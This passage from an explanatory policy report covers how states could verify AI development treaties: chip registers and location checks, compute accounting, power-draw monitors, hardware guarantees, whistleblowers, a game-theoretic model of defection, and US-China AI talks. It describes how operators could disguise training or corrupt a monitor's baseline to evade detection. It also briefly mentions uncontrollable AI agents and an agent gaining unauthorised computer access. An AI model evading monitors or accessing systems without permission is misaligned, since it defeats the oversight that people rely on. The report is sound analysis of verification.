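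| Interviews and whistleblowers | What staff know | Projects whose staff stay silent or don't know the purpose | Anything staff know, including legitimate secrets | Possible now, but nobody knows how well it would work |

### Following the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching the world for secret data centres. Hidden sites may be hard to find, and distributed training could let many small sites act as a single large one. But every advanced chip comes from one of a few factories, where inspectors could record it. They could then check that it reached the declared data centre and install cameras to make sure it stayed there.

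Timing a chip's replies to a server could also help prove where the chip is. A server in a known place sends the chip a coded message, and the chip uses a secret key to produce a reply that no other device can. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within a hundredth of a second, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method's weak point is the key, because anyone who extracts it can put it in another device and make the chip appear to be somewhere it isn't.

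Under a register, each government would have to declare a specific number, which inspectors, exporters and intelligence agencies could later show to be false. The biological convention's yearly returns contain very little that could be disproved this way. But the register would be least reliable for chips sold before it began. Scher's draft treaty would make owners report any group of chips equivalent to more than about eight H100s, worth $200,000 to $300,000. He admits that other governments would have trouble checking whether a state had enforced that rule on its own companies.

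Inspectors would also need to check that nobody had altered the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining one finished device in a thousand in detail. If a state tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them, but if the state tampered with only 100, the chance would be about 10 per cent. The chance of detection would be lower still if examiners sometimes failed to recognise an altered device.

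Inspecting data centres requires no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart think that greater access can often make up for technical methods that aren't ready. But an inspector who counts chips can't tell by looking whether they are running a model for customers or training a banned one. Governments may also fear that inspectors will help spies or saboteurs. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, replies that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. This is a good answer about locations but a less convincing one about model weights, because a thief could steal a copy of a model and use it, which nobody could do with a missile base.

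### Checking what the chips did

Operators could log every hour of chip time, and inspectors could check the log's accuracy. During a training run, the operator would save copies of the model's weights at intervals. Inspectors would then rerun a few short stretches of the training to see whether starting from one saved copy produced the next. They would need computers that both sides trusted not to leak the model, and no such shared facility exists.

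Even good accounting leaves some computing unverified. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm how 95 per cent of them were used, the other 360,000 are enough to run 500 chips all month. Twenty such centres could together hide the work of 10,000 chips, so inspectors would have to add up the unconfirmed chip-hours across the whole country.

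*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that inspectors record a timed digital fingerprint of all traffic in and out of a data centre through the cable that connects it to the outside world. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. Inspectors would not need to attach equipment to every chip, but the method depends on data having no other way out of the building.

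Sensors outside the chip are another option. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, a preprint dated 24 November, Kimpson (2026) tested one by clamping a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and recording its current for 23.4 hours. Earlier studies had used labelled examples to teach software to recognise AI training. The software was right about 97 or 98 per cent of the time, but detection fell as low as 43 per cent when operators disguised training in ways it had not seen.

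Kimpson instead taught his software what the permitted work looked like and had it flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second samples that contained training, including training he had disguised in five different ways. When he alternated short bursts of training with permitted work, the software detected all 188 bursts that could be scored, usually within a few seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

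This is an impressive result for one chip running a small model, but it would not transfer easily to a data centre. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would set off more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, though that rate is uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would presumably involve thousands of chips at once, but a cheat could then use a few chips undisturbed. Kimpson also did not test the detector against an operator who studies it and adjusts the disguise.

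The method depends on an honest recording of permitted work. Kimpson added 18 samples of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, and the monitor then missed all the training in one of the disguised runs. It raised no alarm on permitted work, so inspectors would have seen nothing wrong. Testing the monitor with ordinary training would not have exposed the fault, because it still flagged that training. The lack of an alarm would be strong evidence of compliance if inspectors had supervised the original recording, but almost worthless if the operator had corrupted it. Inspectors in Syria had a similar problem with a false first declaration.

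### Guarantees built into the hardware

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee is a second processor beside an AI chip inside a sealed enclosure. It monitors the data and instructions passing to and from the chip. Depending on the agreement, it could report that the chip had followed the rules without revealing the model, or block operations that would break them. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys or disable the chip.

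A government would have to trust a device that monitors everything its chips do, even if a rival had helped design it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each of two blocs could build its own version of the device's processor to the same specification, and that the device would lock if the two processors produced different outputs. A hidden flaw in one processor would then do no harm unless the other had it too. Both blocs would still have to agree on the enclosure around the processors, and engineers know less about proving that a physical enclosure is secure than about checking software.

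Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, including reliable meters on the chip and proof of how a model was trained, are also the least developed. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and that it would take another four years to spread widely. If they had started in April 2026, it would be widespread some time between late 2031 and 2034. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about a version that attaches to existing chips, which they thought would take under two years to design and test. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around both built-in and attached devices until researchers make substantial progress.

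### People who know

Staff can reveal a secret project that no sensor covers. Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 ways to check restrictions on AI research, and puts whistleblowers first among the methods for finding covert projects. He suggests anonymous channels, rewards, and asylum for informants and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission runs a comparable scheme, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

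If each person on a secret project had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a project of 100 people would have a 63 per cent chance of exposure within the year. The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that the rate in a closed state is far lower. It employed perhaps 65,000 people, and Western governments had good evidence of it only when Vladimir Pasechnik defected, 14 years after the convention took effect. That is about one decisive informant per 900,000 person-years of work. Most of those people did not know the programme was offensive, and leaving the country was hard, but an authoritarian government could impose both conditions on an AI project.

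Inspectors could also interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows them to do at the sites they visit. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable systems, so inspectors could plausibly keep track of many of them. Interviews will become less useful if AI systems take over more of the research, because a government would need fewer researchers who could reveal a violation, though monitoring AI systems would raise fewer privacy objections than monitoring people.

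Under one of Scher's 28 mechanisms, five or more employees from different divisions would sign a statement that their organisation is doing no banned research. This is still an assurance, but a false one would require more people to lie, which makes it riskier only if somebody might later find out.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks: features inside the chips, taps on the data that passes between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If each layer caught half of all serious violations and all were independent, the six together would catch 98 per cent. But the three technical layers mainly monitor chips that inspectors know about. If a project used only unregistered chips, a government might have to rely on the other three layers, which under the same assumptions would catch 88 per cent. Those three could also fail together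 if the project were small and its staff loyal. Baker and colleagues intend each technical layer to include ways of finding hidden chips, but the scheme still depends heavily on how well the register works.

### When breaking an agreement would pay

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when two powers would keep an AI agreement. Each can comply or secretly defect. Once one side detects a violation, both abandon the agreement and race to build more powerful AI. The model uses four quantities:

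- U(C) is what the agreement is worth to each side while both comply. Aarne and Petrie set it at 1.
- U(W) is what it is worth to win the race and avoid catastrophe. A value of 2 would make winning twice as good as mutual compliance.
- P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a major war or loss of control over AI. Each side then gets 0.
- P(W | D) is the probability that the side which defects first wins the race.

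Losing the race is also worth 0. Complying is better than defecting first when:

*U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1*

For example, if U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 10 per cent, the agreement is stable as long as the first defector has less than about a 74 per cent chance of winning. Verification helps by shortening the defector's head start. If the other side notices at once, the defector's chance of winning falls towards 50 per cent.

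If the race were dangerous enough, both sides would stay in the agreement even if the first to defect were certain to win. Aarne and Petrie say this requires a P(doom) above 1 / U(W), but that appears to be a mistake, because their own condition implies 1 − 1 / U(W). The threshold is therefore one third when U(W) is 1.5 and two thirds when U(W) is 3, where their formula would give one third.

The result depends heavily on how much governments value winning. With P(doom) still at 10 per cent, raising U(W) to 2 lowers the threshold from 74 to 56 per cent. If U(W) is above about 2.2, the threshold falls below 50 per cent, and defecting is worthwhile even if the other side notices immediately. Aarne and Petrie say that a state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size would have a U(W) between 2 and 10. Their reassuring example therefore assumes that governments care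 much more about keeping what they have than about gaining more. That may be true of most governments most of the time, but a treaty would also have to work when it isn't.

They acknowledge several simplifications. The model treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction, although most governments would presumably prefer defeat. If losing were worth 0.4 instead of 0, the threshold in their example would fall from 74 to 65 per cent. The model also allows only complete success or failure in the race, and only full compliance or full defection, so it cannot represent a refused inspection or a minor breach. It omits the possibility that a defector with a large lead might slow down and make the race safer, as well as false alarms, which could destroy an agreement that both sides were keeping.

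Aarne and Petrie also compare agreements that only detect violations with agreements enforced by the chips themselves. If a detection-only agreement collapses, both sides still have many unrestricted chips and can start racing at once. Enforcement by the chips prevents most cheating, but a state that bypassed it could get far ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted.

### What the United States and China have agreed

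Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at their summit in Washington in September 2026. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two countries established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* describes a Chinese statement that included both, although Beijing said only that it respected the American term "super intelligence".

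Neither government's published account, as these reports describe it, mentions verification. The two sides have not promised to limit anything, so inspectors would have nothing to check. The Greek outlet InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that the White House had not specified when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover, or what information the two sides would share.

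In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He had earlier suggested that they might discuss AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to terrorists and other non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Exchanging advice about testing is useful, but it doesn't let either side see the other's results.

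Domestic rules also provide little basis for verification. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and Britain tests models by agreement with their developers. Ansari found that the European Union, Britain and the United States all lacked an independent technical way to check the figures developers report.

The incident channel may still produce some evidence. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Reporting such an accident is embarrassing for a government, so the report is more credible than a claim that all is well. The country whose computers the agent entered may also find traces of it, so it could sometimes tell whether the other side had failed to report the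 accident. But the channel would reveal little about a secret training run that caused no accident abroad.

### Whether to start with something weaker

Baker's nuclear study contains the best argument for starting with modest verification. He reviewed three groups of treaties, on the spread of nuclear weapons, American and Soviet arsenals, and nuclear tests. The strongest verification system in each group had no known major failures, while some earlier, weaker systems had missed serious violations. All the strongest systems developed from weaker ones. International inspectors started with research reactors and later covered all of a country's declared nuclear facilities, and the superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

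"No known major failures" is slightly weaker evidence than it sounds, because governments made only a few known attempts to cheat, and nobody can count violations that stayed secret. But the history suggests that officials become more willing to admit inspectors after a limited system has worked without disaster. Baker therefore recommends building an incomplete system for AI that governments could expand quickly in a crisis. He also wants researchers to develop affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets.

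Talking may help even without inspectors. According to VOA, the former American official Chris McGuire said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence between them. Paxton, writing for NTI, worries that if the United States tries to shut China out of advanced AI, Chinese leaders may also become more suspicious of American intentions in biology. That worry is speculative, but the Soviet programme shows that such suspicions can give officials a reason, or at least an excuse, to cheat.

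The objection to having governments exchange statements about AI safety is that members of the Biological Weapons Convention have already tried this approach. They accepted yearly reports instead of binding verification, and 40 years later nobody has the job of checking those reports. Governments could likewise cite their exchange of AI safety statements as a reason to reject inspections.

This objection is strong against exchanging statements but weaker against Baker's proposal. The early nuclear systems covered too little, but inspectors visited the sites they did cover and took measurements, whereas nobody can check the biological returns, which cover a great deal. To follow the nuclear example, the United States and China could start by letting inspectors count the chips at a handful of declared data centres. This would not rule out secret sites, but it would produce a group of trained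 inspectors and a set of figures to check against later evidence.

Such a start would be easier with fewer participants. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, but a commentary from CEPA, a research group in Washington, argues that every additional country makes agreement harder and that talks should not begin at the UN. In the Working Group on the biological convention, for example, any one of nearly 190 members can block a report. An agreement between two countries would leave out other states that could train dangerous models, though at present it would cover the two that most worry each other.

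A small system could also give governments too much confidence. Inspectors could count the chips at five data centres accurately and still miss a secret sixth one, just as none of Iraq's declared nuclear fuel was missing while it ran a secret bomb programme. Governments would have to say openly which violations the inspectors could not have found, and decide in advance what kind of warning would permit further inspection.
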